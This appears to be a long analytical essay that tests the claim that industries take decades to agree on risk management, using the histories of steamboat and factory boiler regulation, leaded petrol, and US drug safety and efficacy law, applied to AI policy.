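# How long industries took to agree on managing risk, and what that suggests for AI

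## The claim that agreement takes decades, and how to test it

Risk management means finding out what harm an activity could do, judging how likely and how bad that harm would be, and keeping it within limits that people will accept. Drug makers, airlines and nuclear plant operators do this under rules shared across their industries. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) had no comparable rules in December 2024, when Holden Karnofsky argued in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that agreeing on them "could take decades". Karnofsky was a visiting scholar at Carnegie California, part of the think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

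The claim has two parts. People would first have to reach some level of consensus on the full range of harms that AI might do. Companies would then have to develop solid ways of managing those harms and use them widely. Karnofsky estimates that the two together would take decades but does not say how the time would divide between them. The division matters because a field that agrees on its hazards in five years but takes another thirty to get companies to act has a different problem from one that spends most of that time reaching agreement.

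Karnofsky adds that a slow path would be in line with the history of risk management in other industries. That sentence has an endnote, but the article's main text names no industry that took decades and gives no dates. The article does compare AI with nuclear power and medicines, but to describe how narrow the scope of risk assessment is in those industries today, not how long they took to narrow it. Risk assessors at nuclear plants concentrate on accidents that could damage the reactor core and release radioactivity, and the US Food and Drug Administration generally asks for studies of a drug's effects on health indicators chosen in advance.

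Karnofsky argues the case about AI itself more fully. The concerns range from invasions of privacy and lost jobs to automated cyberattacks and AI agents that work to disempower people, and experts dispute many of them. Even one concern raises many questions. To assess the risk that AI will help someone make a biological weapon, an analyst would want to know which steps of the work AI can speed up, for which weapons and for what kind of person, and how to tell which systems can do it. Such systems did not yet exist when Karnofsky wrote, so there were no incidents to study and no accident statistics. He thought it might be impossible to get good answers until the systems existed and were already dangerous.

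In a companion paper from six days earlier, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) gave a shorter figure, writing that companies "could be waiting for years" if they held back their safety policies until they had thoroughly researched every component. This is compatible with the estimate of decades, which is the time for a whole field to agree on which AI abilities are dangerous, how to test for them and what to do about them, rather than for one company to research those questions itself.

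Whether the longer figure is right matters a good deal for policy. Some people want AI development to wait until risk management is mature enough to give high assurance, and others cite the same immaturity as a reason to delay regulation while development continues. Either delay might be tolerable if maturity is three or four years off, but both look much worse if it is thirty years off. Karnofsky's preferred approach, in which companies publish rough policies early and keep revising them, would then look better by comparison.

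Karnofsky had been gathering history for some time before he made the claim. In *Seeking (Paid) Case Studies on Standards*, Karnofsky (2023) offered at least $75 an hour, for up to 50 hours a study, to people who would write up how standards had worked in other fields. He already had the impression that standards often take a very long time to form and spread, and hoped that studying them would help AI standards develop faster. He received several dozen studies. The following June, in *Case studies on social-welfare-based standards in various industries*, Karnofsky (2024) released a spreadsheet of links to those he had permission to share, on subjects including drug development, bank capital rules and doping controls in boxing. He wrote that he had found them informative but had not written up his reflections. The collection could therefore inform an estimate of how long agreement takes,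 but it doesn't include one. Although Karnofsky asked for failures too, the collection also leans towards fields that ended up with some kind of standard, so it will tend to miss industries that never reached agreement.

Karnofsky also has a stake in the question. He disclosed at the end of the article that he is married to the president of Anthropic, an AI company, and through her has financial exposure to both Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI. He began working full-time at Anthropic in January 2025 and led the rewriting of its safety framework, the published policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them (Karnofsky, 2026, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours remarked in its introduction to an interview with him (*Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*) that, because of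 his wife's position, nobody could see him as independent wherever he worked. If agreement is decades away, policies that AI companies write and revise for themselves look like the best available option, and AI companies gain from that conclusion. His stake doesn't make the historical claim false, and anyone can check the dates without relying on his judgement.

### Risk, scope, criterion, standard, regulation

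Testing the claim requires a few terms, which a playground can illustrate. Risk combines the chance of a harm with how bad the harm would be. Suppose one child a month sprains a wrist on one climbing frame, and one child every fifty years fractures a skull on another. Fifty years of monthly sprains is 600 sprains, so the two frames carry equal risk if people treat a fractured skull as 600 times as bad as a sprained wrist. Someone has to choose that ratio, and reasonable parents will choose differently.

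Scope is the list of harms that the town agrees to assess and control. It should include falls and gaps that could trap a child's head, while sunburn and bullying at the top of the ladder are arguable. An acceptance criterion is a stated level of risk above which the climbing frame must close, such as one serious head injury per million visits. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, in which Behrens and Özcan compare AI with nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, reports that government agencies in those four industries commonly define the acceptable level of risk and developers must show that they meet it.

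A standard is a published specification of good practice, such as how deep the bark chippings should be under a climbing frame of a given height. Following it is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. A regulation has the force of law from the start, so if a council orders every playground in town to lay soft ground, it can fine an operator who leaves the asphalt bare. Often legislators set the duty and a standards body supplies the technical content. The European Union chose this arrangement for its AI Act. Soon after negotiators agreed on the law, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) pointed out that companies would depend on standards from industry-led organisations to assess and reduce risks, but that those standards were still incomplete and immature compared with the ones in similar industries.

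### Four milestones

Here, a risk-management consensus means broad agreement, though not unanimity, among firms, regulators and experts on scope, the method of assessment, acceptable risk and required practice. Agreement on these four points develops over time, so a fair test has to date each one separately.

| Milestone | What has to happen | On the playground |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Naming the hazard | Someone describes the harm and its cause in public | A doctor reports head injuries from falls onto asphalt |
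| 2. Sharing scope and method | Firms, experts and regulators work from the same list of harms and assess them in the same way | Makers and inspectors drop the same dummy head from the same height |
| 3. Setting an acceptance criterion | A body with authority states how much risk is too much | The council publishes a limit and closes frames that exceed it |
| 4. Making the practice common or required | Most operators take the precaution, or a law obliges them to | Soft ground lies under most frames in the country |

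A hazard may be named long before it appears on a shared list. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that has long warned of catastrophe from AI, gives an example from the petroleum industry. Oil companies often class a risk as "unknown" if the organisation did not expect it, even if someone on the staff knew all about it. The risk becomes "known" once the company has formally documented it, with either a manager's explicit sign-off or a plan to reduce it. Investigators of accidents and near misses are responsible for moving risks from "unknown" to "known". By the same reasoning, an engineer's early warning shows only when a hazard was named, and the hazard joins a shared list later, once institutions take up the warning.

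A method can also exist for years before authorities rely on it. American officials had a full probabilistic study of reactor accidents in 1975, but critics attacked it harshly and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) disavowed its executive summary, according to the agency's short history, NRC's *Reactor Safety Study*. The commission issued its formal policy statement on such methods in 1995. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Perspective on NRC's PRA Policy Statement* (2021) dates the start of the period leading to that statement to the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

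The order of the milestones can also vary. A council may require soft ground in playgrounds before anyone has measured how much it helps, and manufacturers may all lower their climbing frames because one of them lost a lawsuit.

### Whose agreement counts

That looseness arises because scientists, firms and legislators decide separately and for different reasons. Scientists settle a question when the evidence leaves little to argue about, but their agreement doesn't oblige anyone to act. A firm weighs the cost of a precaution against possible lawsuits, the price of insurance and what its competitors are doing, so it may refuse a precaution that every expert recommends, or take one while its own experts still disagree. Legislators need a majority, and a disaster can give them one within weeks, whatever the state of the science. A legal duty can change what firms do without changing what they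 believe, though it may change neither if it isn't enforced.

Anthropic changed its practice before the science was settled. In May 2025 it turned on a stricter tier of safeguards, directed in part at novices who might use its models to make chemical or biological weapons, because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Karnofsky reports that more than nine months later, after considerable work that included a randomised controlled trial, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. The date of agreement therefore depends on whether it is measured by what the company did, which gives May 2025, or by what scientists had established, which gives no date yet.

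Karnofsky's account of what he wanted from company safety frameworks in 2023 makes the same distinctions. He hoped that a published policy would push a company to get its safeguards ready, that governments would later find it easier to require practices companies had already tried, and that the whole exercise would move people towards a common understanding of the risks. Any one of these could happen without the others. His December 2024 claim covers common understanding and widely used practices but does not mention a legal duty, so an industry could satisfy it through voluntary standards alone.

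### When the clock starts and stops

People in medicine often repeat that research evidence takes 17 years to reach clinical practice. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) found three separate estimates of 17 years, each measuring a different interval. One, calculated by adding together the results of several studies, ran from original research to implementation. Another ran from early publications on the care of newborn babies to the most recent paper. The third concerned the development of drugs for the market. The estimates matched by coincidence, which made the figure seem better supported than it was.

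Morris and colleagues collected 23 papers that measured delays in health research, but could compare few of them because their start and end points differed. One study found that drugs took 28 years, within a range of 11 to 67, to get from the scientific research that made them possible to the market. Another found that they took 8.2 years from the start of clinical testing to marketing approval. Both results can be correct because they cover different periods. Only one of the 23 papers followed a discovery all the way into everyday practice, which is the end point that matters most to patients and the hardest to date.

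The time an industry took to agree on managing risk can be measured from at least three plausible starting points: the discovery behind the technology, its first commercial use and its first mass use. With four milestones as possible end points, that gives twelve answers, and the choice of country can add more. For AI, the choice of starting point nearly decides the result. Researchers named the field in 1956, so measured from then, AI had gone 68 years without consensus when Karnofsky wrote, and "decades" was already true. But 1956 is a poor starting point for his purpose, because he was concerned with the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, now usually called frontier AI, and the programs of 1956 posed none of the dangers on his list. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, a general-purpose language model, in 2020, and ChatGPT brought such models to a mass public near the end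 of 2022. Measured from 2020, the field was four years old when he wrote, and measured from 2022, it was two.

First commercial use is the fairest starting point for comparing industries. From then on, a firm is exposing customers or bystanders to harm for money, and has reasons both to manage the risk and to play it down. Discovery is too early, because years may pass before anyone outside a laboratory is in danger. Mass use is too late for any industry that hurt people while it was still small, but its date is also worth recording, because a hazard that affects millions draws a different kind of attention from one that affects hundreds.

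The delay can be divided at the date when somebody first named the hazard. Between first commercial use and that date, the industry was mostly ignorant of the hazard, and research might shorten this period. From then until safe practice became common, some people knew about the hazard but the industry as a whole had not acted. Karnofsky's explanation for AI relies on ignorance, since the questions are hard and the systems that would answer them do not exist yet. If the long delays in other industries came mainly after somebody had named the hazard, the history would support his figure but cast doubt on his reason for it.

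The dates alone also don't show how much time agreement required. An industry that ignored a known danger for thirty years may have needed only two or three to agree once people began to try. To find that out, one has to look at what the firms, scientists and officials were doing in between, and at what finally made them act.

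## Steam boilers and leaded petrol: known hazards, late agreement

Robert Fulton launched the first commercially successful steamboat on the Hudson in 1807. The first deadly boiler explosion on an American steamboat came nine years later, when a boiler on the *Washington* burst near Marietta, Ohio, scalding most of the crew and killing several of them. In 1817 a panel advising Philadelphia's city council could not say why boilers exploded, but it recommended that builders test them much as gunmakers tested barrels. It also recommended two safety valves on each boat, one of them locked to prevent the crew from tampering with it. The state legislature ignored the advice, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. Congress did not write similar precautions into law until 1852, and factories had no national code until 1915.

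### What the Franklin Institute found

Congress first discussed steamboat boiler explosions in 1824, after one on the *Aetna* killed 13 people in New York harbour, but it did not pass the proposed bill. In 1830 an explosion on the *Helen McGregor* at Memphis killed about 60 people, and the House asked the Treasury Secretary, Samuel Ingham, to investigate. Ingham sent out two men, but they met owners and officers who refused to help because they thought explosions were none of the government's business. He then paid for experiments at the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society of mechanics and scientists, with what historians regard as the first federal grant for scientific research.

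The institute's team, led by the scientist Alexander Dallas Bache, built one small boiler with glass walls and another of iron, and blew up others in a quarry. Many people believed that water inside a boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, and that the hydrogen then exploded. Bache's team showed that the water didn't break down. A reputable engineer had argued that water pumped into an overheated boiler would instantly turn to steam with enough force to burst it. When the team tried this, the pressure fell, and it fell further as they added more water. They also burst a boiler by raising the pressure gradually, which western steamboat men had thought impossible. A second team measured how heat weakened iron and copper. The institute sent its findings to Congress in 1836 and 1837, along with proposals for inspection, minimum standards and penalties.

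Few of the men who ran the boilers heard about any of this. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, point out that the institute printed only 500 copies of the report besides the version in its own journal. They date wider understanding to 1849, when the Commissioner of Patents printed 10,000 copies of a report with long extracts from it. Even then, some engineers would not read about the subject. In December 1850 the engineer of the *Knoxville* refused to buy a pamphlet on explosions because he thought he understood his business, and his boilers blew up the same day (Bernhardt, 2008, *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*). In 1872 a trade magazine was still rebutting the theory that electricity caused explosions, according to the historical collection *Boiler Explosions*.

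### The laws of 1838 and 1852

In April 1838 the *Moselle* exploded just above Cincinnati with about 300 people aboard. Langlois and colleagues put the dead at 151, but *Invention & Technology* reports 117 survivors, which would imply a higher toll. The Senate had passed a steamboat bill that January, but the House had refused to act on it. Within eleven weeks of the explosion, Congress passed *An Act to provide for the better security of the lives* of steamboat passengers.

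The act required owners to have their boilers inspected every six months but set no test. An inspector only had to state his opinion that a boiler was "sound and fit for use", and the owner paid him five dollars for each inspection. Congress also declared that an explosion was evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise. Few victims sued, partly because many owners had no money to pay damages. Opponents doubted that any law was necessary, and a Senate committee report that Ruggles submitted in 1840 recorded their argument that nobody could suppose owners would neglect safety.

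In 1852 the U.S. Congress finally set measurable standards for inspecting boilers on passenger steamers. Each year inspectors had to fill every high-pressure boiler with water and pump it up to one and a half times its working pressure. A new boiler 42 inches across, made of good quarter-inch iron, could work at no more than 110 pounds per square inch, and inspectors rated other boilers by comparing their strength with that one's. Boats had to keep the water at least four inches above the flues, even when stopped at a landing, and inspectors could put one safety valve beyond the crew's reach. The pressure limit was an acceptance criterion, although Congress did not express it as a tolerable number of deaths.

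Estimates of deaths from American steamboat explosions up to 1848 range from about 2,200 to 3,300. The encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852* attributes more than 700 deaths to seven explosions in the eight months before the second act. That looks too high, because the rates in Langlois and colleagues imply about 150 deaths on the western rivers in all of 1851 and 240 in 1852, and most of the country's explosions happened on those rivers.

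The historian John G. Burke, in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966), attributed the two acts to the failure of an unregulated system. In his account, public outcry and pressure from people with technical knowledge gradually weakened the belief that owners' self-interest would protect passengers. Langlois and colleagues used traffic estimates to check whether the unregulated system had failed. They estimated an average of 0.044 explosions per million person-miles for 1825–29 and 0.009 for 1847–51, a fall of four-fifths before the second act. Travel grew so fast that deaths still rose, from about 30 in 1825 to 150 in 1851, and passengers and newspapers saw the deaths rather than the drop in explosions per mile travelled.

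Langlois and colleagues detected an effect from the 1852 act but not from the 1838 act. Explosions averaged 0.002 per million person-miles from 1853 to 1860. Projecting the earlier trend forward, they estimate that without the 1852 act the rate would have been more than four times the actual rate in 1853, but less than twice the actual rate by 1860. The act may therefore have brought forward a level of safety that the industry was already slowly approaching. Better pumps and gauges also came into use around 1850 and may explain part of the drop.

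Missing knowledge explains only part of the delay. The Philadelphia panel proposed a pressure test and a locked valve in 1817 without knowing why boilers burst, and Congress adopted both 35 years later. The Franklin Institute's committee thought nobody would pass regulations until someone could explain the explosions, so the institute's experiments may have done more to persuade legislators than to identify the remedy. Sixteen years still passed between the institute's first report and an effective law. Much of the opposition during that time concerned property rights and whether the government had the right to interfere.

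Even the effective law did not fully control how crews ran their boilers. Bernhardt reports that western boats usually ran at 175 to 200 pounds per square inch and that inspectors were satisfied if they could hold them to 170. By 1855 the Treasury had put an automatic safety guard on hundreds of boats. Engineers resisted it because it took away control of their machinery, and they had some reason to object, since the guard apparently did not work well. It had disappeared by the early 1860s.

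### Factory boilers and the 1915 code

The deadliest explosion came in April 1865, thirteen years after Congress made inspection compulsory for passenger steamboats. Three of the four boilers on the *Sultana* exploded near Memphis, and more than 1,500 of the roughly 2,200 people aboard died. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, an account by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, says that inspections were virtually nonexistent at the time, which describes factories better than passenger steamboats. It adds that the country, preoccupied with the aftermath of the Civil War, had little interest in a full investigation.

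The steamboat laws rested on Congress's authority over navigable waters, so they did not apply to boilers on land. From 1866 an insurer, Hartford Steam Boiler, filled part of this gap by inspecting the boilers it insured, because it would have to pay if they burst. Manufacturers adopted its specifications in 1889, according to Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years*. But insurance was voluntary, and factories kept raising their boiler pressures. ASME counts more than 2,000 explosions in the 1880s, its first decade, and about 100,000 boilers in service by 1890, so on average at least one boiler in 500 exploded each year.

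Inspection also could not detect every defect. In March 1905, a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. *The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (1905), published in the insurer's magazine *The Locomotive*, says that the boiler had been inspected and insured since its construction in 1891, and that an inspector had found no defects twelve weeks before it burst. The likely cause was a crack hidden where one plate overlapped another. The insurer had an interest in calling the crack undetectable, but two state inspectors agreed at the inquest that no known test would have found it. The only reliable remedy was to change the design. Engineers already knew that overlapping seams could crack in this way, and by 1900 builders could instead join plates edge to edge.

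Massachusetts legislators spent two years on the problem and created a Board of Boiler Rules, the first of its kind in the country according to the National Board, the boiler inspectors' association. As other states wrote their own rules, manufacturers had to satisfy each of them. The chairman of a group campaigning for uniform laws recalled a boiler that carried 22 different stamps. By then, companies that did not want regulation had a commercial reason to want one set of rules. In 1911 ASME's president, who also ran a boiler company, proposed a national code. A former member of the Massachusetts board chaired the drafting committee, which included boiler makers, professors, an insurance engineer and a steel producer, according to ASME and Brennan.

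The code appeared in the spring of 1915, less than four years after ASME formed the committee. Its 114 pages set rules for materials, construction and working pressures. It prohibited overlapping lengthwise seams in larger boilers, which ruled out new boilers of the Brockton type. Some manufacturers objected to the pressure limits, and railway managers wanted different inspection rules. The code had no legal force until a state adopted it. South Carolina, the last state without a boiler law, passed one in 2005 after 20 bills in 30 years. The National Board blames the delay on opposition from businesses that used pressure equipment, and on supporters who failed to talk to those businesses or work closely with legislators.

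Drafting the code therefore took less than four of the 99 years that had passed since the *Washington*. Engineers learned things in between, but the pressure test that inspectors used on the rivers from 1852 would have worked equally well in factories. No authority was willing to impose it there, and the industry did not want one to until states began making incompatible rules.

### Leaded petrol

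Boiler makers eventually gained from a common rule, but the companies that sold leaded petrol had no such reason to want one. They also paid for most of the research on whether their product was safe. Tetraethyl lead, an additive that stops fuel from igniting unevenly in an engine, went on sale in Ohio in February 1923. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, and four months earlier, in October 1922, a scientist at the US Public Health Service had warned that lead dust from exhausts could threaten public health on busy roads.

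In October 1924 five workers died of lead poisoning at Standard Oil's Bayway works in New Jersey, and about 35 others fell ill, some with hallucinations and tremors. Workers had also died at plants run by General Motors and DuPont. New York City banned leaded petrol, and in May 1925 the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, which General Motors and Standard Oil had set up to market the lead additive, suspended sales. The US Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, called a conference that month, where an Ethyl executive called the additive an apparent gift of God. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, feared that it would poison the public too slowly for anyone to notice. The industry opposed any ban without evidence of harm, while critics wanted the fuel shown to be safe before it was sold.

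Cumming appointed a committee, which examined 252 garage workers, drivers and others in Ohio over a few months. In January 1926 it found no good grounds for prohibiting leaded petrol. It also warned that wider use might produce less obvious chronic disease, and urged the government to continue the research. The government let the work lapse and Ethyl resumed sales.

Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical adviser, was the leading authority on lead for the next four decades. He ran a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati with money from the companies concerned. He argued that lead occurred naturally in the human body, that people excreted what they took in, and that it did no harm below a fairly high level in the blood. His studies of workers helped factories prevent acute poisoning, but they could not show what small doses did to children. As long as almost nobody else had funding to study the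 subject, the companies could ask critics for data that no one was collecting.

In *Contaminated and Natural Lead Environments of Man* (1965), Clair Patterson, a geochemist who had used lead to date the Earth, disputed the idea that typical lead levels in people were natural. From the amount of lead in rocks, soil and seawater, he estimated how much people would have in their bodies without industry, and concluded that the average American had about 100 times as much. Kehoe had mistaken a common level for a natural one. Patterson had shown contamination, but not that it made anyone ill. He soon lost his oil industry funding.

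Herbert Needleman and colleagues reported evidence of harm in *Deficits in Psychologic and Classroom Performance of Children with Elevated Dentine Lead Levels* (1979). They collected milk teeth from schoolchildren in two towns near Boston, because teeth store lead over years while blood mostly reflects recent exposure. None of the children had been diagnosed with lead poisoning. The 58 with high lead levels had an average IQ of 102.1, compared with 106.6 for the 100 with low levels, and none of the 39 other variables the team examined explained the gap. Teachers who didn't know the children's lead levels had also rated 2,146 of them, and reports of distractibility and similar problems rose steadily with lead.

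An observational study of this size could not settle the matter, and in 1983 a panel advising the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) judged that it neither supported nor refuted the claim of harm. The panel's criticisms led to a better analysis, after which the agency accepted the result. In 1991 two psychologists who had been expert witnesses for lead companies accused Needleman of misconduct. Federal investigators cleared him three years later. The accusation took up years of his time and did not change the finding.

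The American phase-out had begun before Needleman published. From 1975, most new American cars had catalytic converters to meet limits on other pollutants, and these cars needed unleaded fuel because lead ruins the converters. The EPA also ordered cuts on health grounds in 1973. Ethyl sued, and in 1976 an appeals court ruled that the agency could act on a significant risk without waiting for proof of harm. National surveys then found that average blood lead fell by 37 per cent between 1976 and 1980, closely following the decline of lead in petrol. The EPA cut the permitted amount of lead by about 90 per cent in 1985 and 1986, and a ban in 1996 ended the last US sales of leaded petrol for road vehicles.

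Ignorance explains part of the 50-year delay between the first sale of leaded petrol and the EPA's 1973 order. Nobody had good evidence on how low doses affected children, and Patterson and others developed reliable methods for measuring traces of lead only after the Second World War. But the 1926 committee had identified the gap and asked for public research, so much of that ignorance lasted because the government left the subject to companies with a stake in the results.

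Countries that kept selling leaded petrol after the 1980s mostly knew it was harmful. They continued because refineries would have to pay to replace it and because old cars still used it. In 2010 Innospec, a leading maker of the lead additive, admitted bribing officials in Indonesia and Iraq to protect its sales. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021, though some small aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

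## Medicines, 1906 to the present

A federal law of 1906 required American drug companies only to label their products truthfully. In 1925, when critics wanted the makers of leaded petrol to show that it was safe before selling it, drug companies did not have to do this for medicines either. Congress added a requirement for proof of safety in 1938 and for proof that a drug works in 1962. Regulators came to combine the two by asking whether a drug's benefits outweigh its harms.

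### Truthful labels

Patent medicines, branded remedies that mostly had no patent, accounted for 72 per cent of American drug sales by 1900, according to the historian Suzanne White Junod's *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials*. Many had no active ingredient. Others contained opium or alcohol, and journalists reported that soothing syrups had killed babies. The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors, wanted the federal government to evaluate new medicines, but could not get this into the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906. The act let officials seize adulterated or mislabelled drugs and required companies to name any of eleven dangerous ingredients on the label. Many companies dropped those ingredients rather than name them.

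The act did little about false claims of a cure. In 1911, in a case about Dr. Johnson's Cure for Cancer, the Supreme Court ruled that the ban on false labels covered only a drug's ingredients and identity. Congress then prohibited false claims of a cure, but only where the seller intended to defraud, which was hard to prove. In the mid-1930s the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) seized Banbar, a diabetes remedy made of milk sugar and horsetail that some diabetics were taking instead of insulin. The maker presented grateful letters from customers. Officials presented death certificates for some of the same customers, but the court found no intent to defraud, and Banbar stayed on sale.

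### Proof of safety

In June 1937 a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a new drug against streptococcal infections. The company's chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell, named it Elixir Sulfanilamide and sent out 633 shipments. Diethylene glycol destroys the kidneys, and more than 100 people in 15 states died, many of them children with sore throats, as Ballentine recounts in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981).

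Existing science was enough to prevent those deaths. Medical journals had already reported that the solvent was toxic, and a few tests on animals would have confirmed it. But companies could legally sell untested drugs, even poisonous ones. The FDA could seize this one only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no authority to act. Nearly all of the FDA's 239 inspectors and chemists went looking for the bottles, and with help from local officials they recovered all but about 6 of the 240 gallons.

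Reformers had been trying to replace the 1906 act since 1933, according to USP, the body that publishes American standards for medicines. President Roosevelt signed the new act in June 1938, eight months after doctors reported the first deaths. Companies now had to submit evidence of a drug's safety before selling it. Legislators had added this requirement after the disaster, with little discussion. If the FDA didn't object within 60 days, which it could extend to 180, the company could begin selling. Congress did not specify which tests a company had to run.

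Regulators applying the safety rule soon had to consider effectiveness as well. A useless remedy for a mild complaint may do no harm, but a useless cancer drug can kill by keeping someone from seeking treatment, so the FDA rejected such products as unsafe. In the 1950s Ralph Smith, an official in its Bureau of Medicine, held that a drug was unsafe if the possibility of benefit did not offset its potential to kill or injure. Officials could not apply that test without knowing whether a drug worked, and companies rarely sent them good enough evidence to tell.

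### Why doctors needed controlled trials

William Goodrich, a chief counsel of the FDA, later recalled how companies collected their evidence. A company doctor would hand out samples to local physicians, and one would write back, "I tried it out on eight patients and they all got along fine." Such a letter didn't show what would have happened to those eight patients without the drug. A few recoveries are good evidence that a treatment works if almost everyone with the disease otherwise dies, but they show very little if many patients recover anyway.

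Doctors met both situations when they tested the antibiotic streptomycin against tuberculosis in the 1940s. Tuberculosis of the membranes around the brain had almost always been fatal, so any survivors were convincing evidence that the drug worked. But patients with tuberculosis of the lungs often recovered even from very advanced disease, as Crofton explains in *The MRC randomized trial of streptomycin and its legacy* (2004). Britain could afford only a small amount of the drug after the war. Austin Bradford Hill, a statistician advising the country's Medical Research Council, argued that it would be unethical not to find out how much streptomycin added to bed rest, the standard treatment.

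The researchers recruited patients aged 15 to 30 with severe, recent disease in both lungs. They prepared numbered envelopes, each containing a card that assigned the patient to streptomycin or to bed rest alone, and used random numbers to set the order. Staff opened the next envelope only after accepting a patient, so no doctor could steer healthier patients towards the drug. Three specialists graded the chest X-rays without knowing who had received it. The patients did not know they were in a trial, which would be unacceptable today.

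By Crofton's count, 4 of the 55 patients on streptomycin died within six months, compared with 15 of the 52 on bed rest alone. After a year, the totals were 12 (22 per cent) and 24 (46 per cent). A letter about eight patients was weak evidence that a drug worked, because 37 of the 52 patients on bed rest survived six months without it. A doctor who gave eight similar patients an ineffective drug could expect five or six to survive that long.

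In the streptomycin trial, 47 of the 55 treated patients still had tuberculosis bacteria in their sputum after six months. Many had improved and then got worse as the bacteria became resistant. Junod's claim that the trial showed conclusively that streptomycin could cure tuberculosis is therefore too strong. Crofton, who coordinated the trial at one of the hospitals, concluded that doctors could not rely on streptomycin alone. Later trials showed that adding a second drug worked far better and reduced resistance.

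Comparing treatments was an old idea. The naval surgeon James Lind had tested six remedies for scurvy on twelve sailors and reported in 1753 that oranges and lemons worked, though the British Navy did not supply citrus to its ships until 1795. In the United States, the law also discouraged experiments. As late as 1934, state courts expected doctors to keep to accepted methods, and researchers who tried others risked malpractice claims. In 1935 Michigan's Supreme Court accepted that medicine could not progress without some experimentation. In 1951, after the streptomycin trial, one expert estimated that 45 per cent of clinical trials still had no control group.

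### Proof that a drug works

In the late 1950s Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on the high price of medicines. Drug companies defended their profits by pointing to the cost of research, which led senators to ask how good the research was. Louis Lasagna, an expert on drug testing, told them that adequately controlled comparisons of drugs were "almost impossible to find". Kefauver now had evidence to support a new law, but he did not yet have enough votes to pass one.

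Thalidomide changed that. A West German company had sold it as a sedative since 1957, and in late 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia linked it to missing or shortened limbs in newborns. It harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide. Doctors could identify the cause from case reports because such defects were otherwise extremely rare. In the United States, an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had held up approval while she asked for more evidence of safety. The American company had nevertheless given samples to doctors, who passed them on to patients without saying the drug was experimental. According to Junod, more than a dozen American babies were affected. Kelsey recalled that years of fighting over the drug laws "suddenly melted away".

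The amendments of October 1962 required a company to provide "substantial evidence" that a new drug worked, drawn from "adequate and well-controlled" investigations. A company could no longer start selling a drug just because the FDA had missed a deadline, and researchers had to obtain informed consent from the people they tested drugs on. Lawyers did not consider "substantial evidence" a demanding standard, but the requirement for controlled studies, a last-minute compromise, was stricter than companies fully realized. A government lawyer saw immediately that the wording "gives us all kinds of power".

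The main new requirement, proof of effectiveness, had little to do with the thalidomide disaster. Thalidomide worked as a sedative but was unsafe, and the 1938 act already covered safety and had given Kelsey the grounds to delay the drug. An article in the magazine of the Cato Institute (2024), a think tank that favours limited government, argues that the FDA might well have approved thalidomide in the end. It quotes two drug researchers who believed that even the 1962 rules would not have kept the drug off the market. They may be right, since rats and mice, the usual test animals, are much less sensitive to thalidomide than people. But the case for requiring proof of effectiveness rested on the poor studies that Kefauver's witnesses had described, and thalidomide's main role was to win the votes for it.

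### The drugs already on sale

Congress also required the FDA to review the effectiveness of every drug it had allowed onto the market since 1938 on evidence of safety alone. These drugs numbered more than 3,400, according to the FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)*. In 1966 the agency hired the National Academy of Sciences, whose 30 panels of experts rated each claim made for the drugs on a scale from effective to ineffective.

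Removing the drugs that failed review was harder than identifying them. Manufacturers could demand a formal hearing for each drug, and courts blocked the FDA's first attempts to withdraw products. In September 1969 the agency defined an adequate and well-controlled study and ruled out uncontrolled studies as evidence of effectiveness. Robert Temple, who joined the agency in 1972, remembered most of the old studies as "inadequate beyond belief". The agency also refused to hold a hearing unless the manufacturer could offer positive results from at least two trials. The courts upheld these rules, and by the end of 1971 the FDA had dealt with dozens of hearing requests without granting any.

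By 1984 the review had covered 3,443 products, according to the encyclopedia entry *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation*. The FDA had found 2,225 effective and 1,051 not effective, a failure rate of almost a third, and 167 were still pending. Junod likewise reports that the review removed more than 1,000 drugs and combinations.

Part of the review continued after 1984, the year histories often give for its end. That year the FDA estimated that companies were still selling about 1,800 products under review, as Citeline reported in *FDA's LIST OF DRUGS MARKETED WITHOUT APPROVED NDAs*. The agency issued final decisions on two groups of drugs as late as spring 2022, and it still listed six open proceedings, including one on amphetamines. Companies may keep selling a drug while its case is open, so for some products a requirement that Congress passed in 1962 has gone unenforced for six decades.

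### Side effects after approval

Even a well-run trial misses some harms. The largest trials before approval usually involve several hundred to several thousand people, too few to reveal many rare side effects. Doctors then prescribe the drug to patients who are older, sicker or taking other medicines. *Postmarketing Surveillance of Prescription Drugs* (1982), a report for Congress, concluded that new side effects would "inevitably be discovered" once a drug was on sale.

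The AMA had started a register of side effects in the 1950s but could not make anyone contribute to it. After 1962 American companies had to pass on reports of side effects to the FDA. In 1964 Britain launched its Yellow Card scheme, under which doctors report suspected reactions to the authorities. In 1968 the World Health Organization began pooling reports from ten countries.

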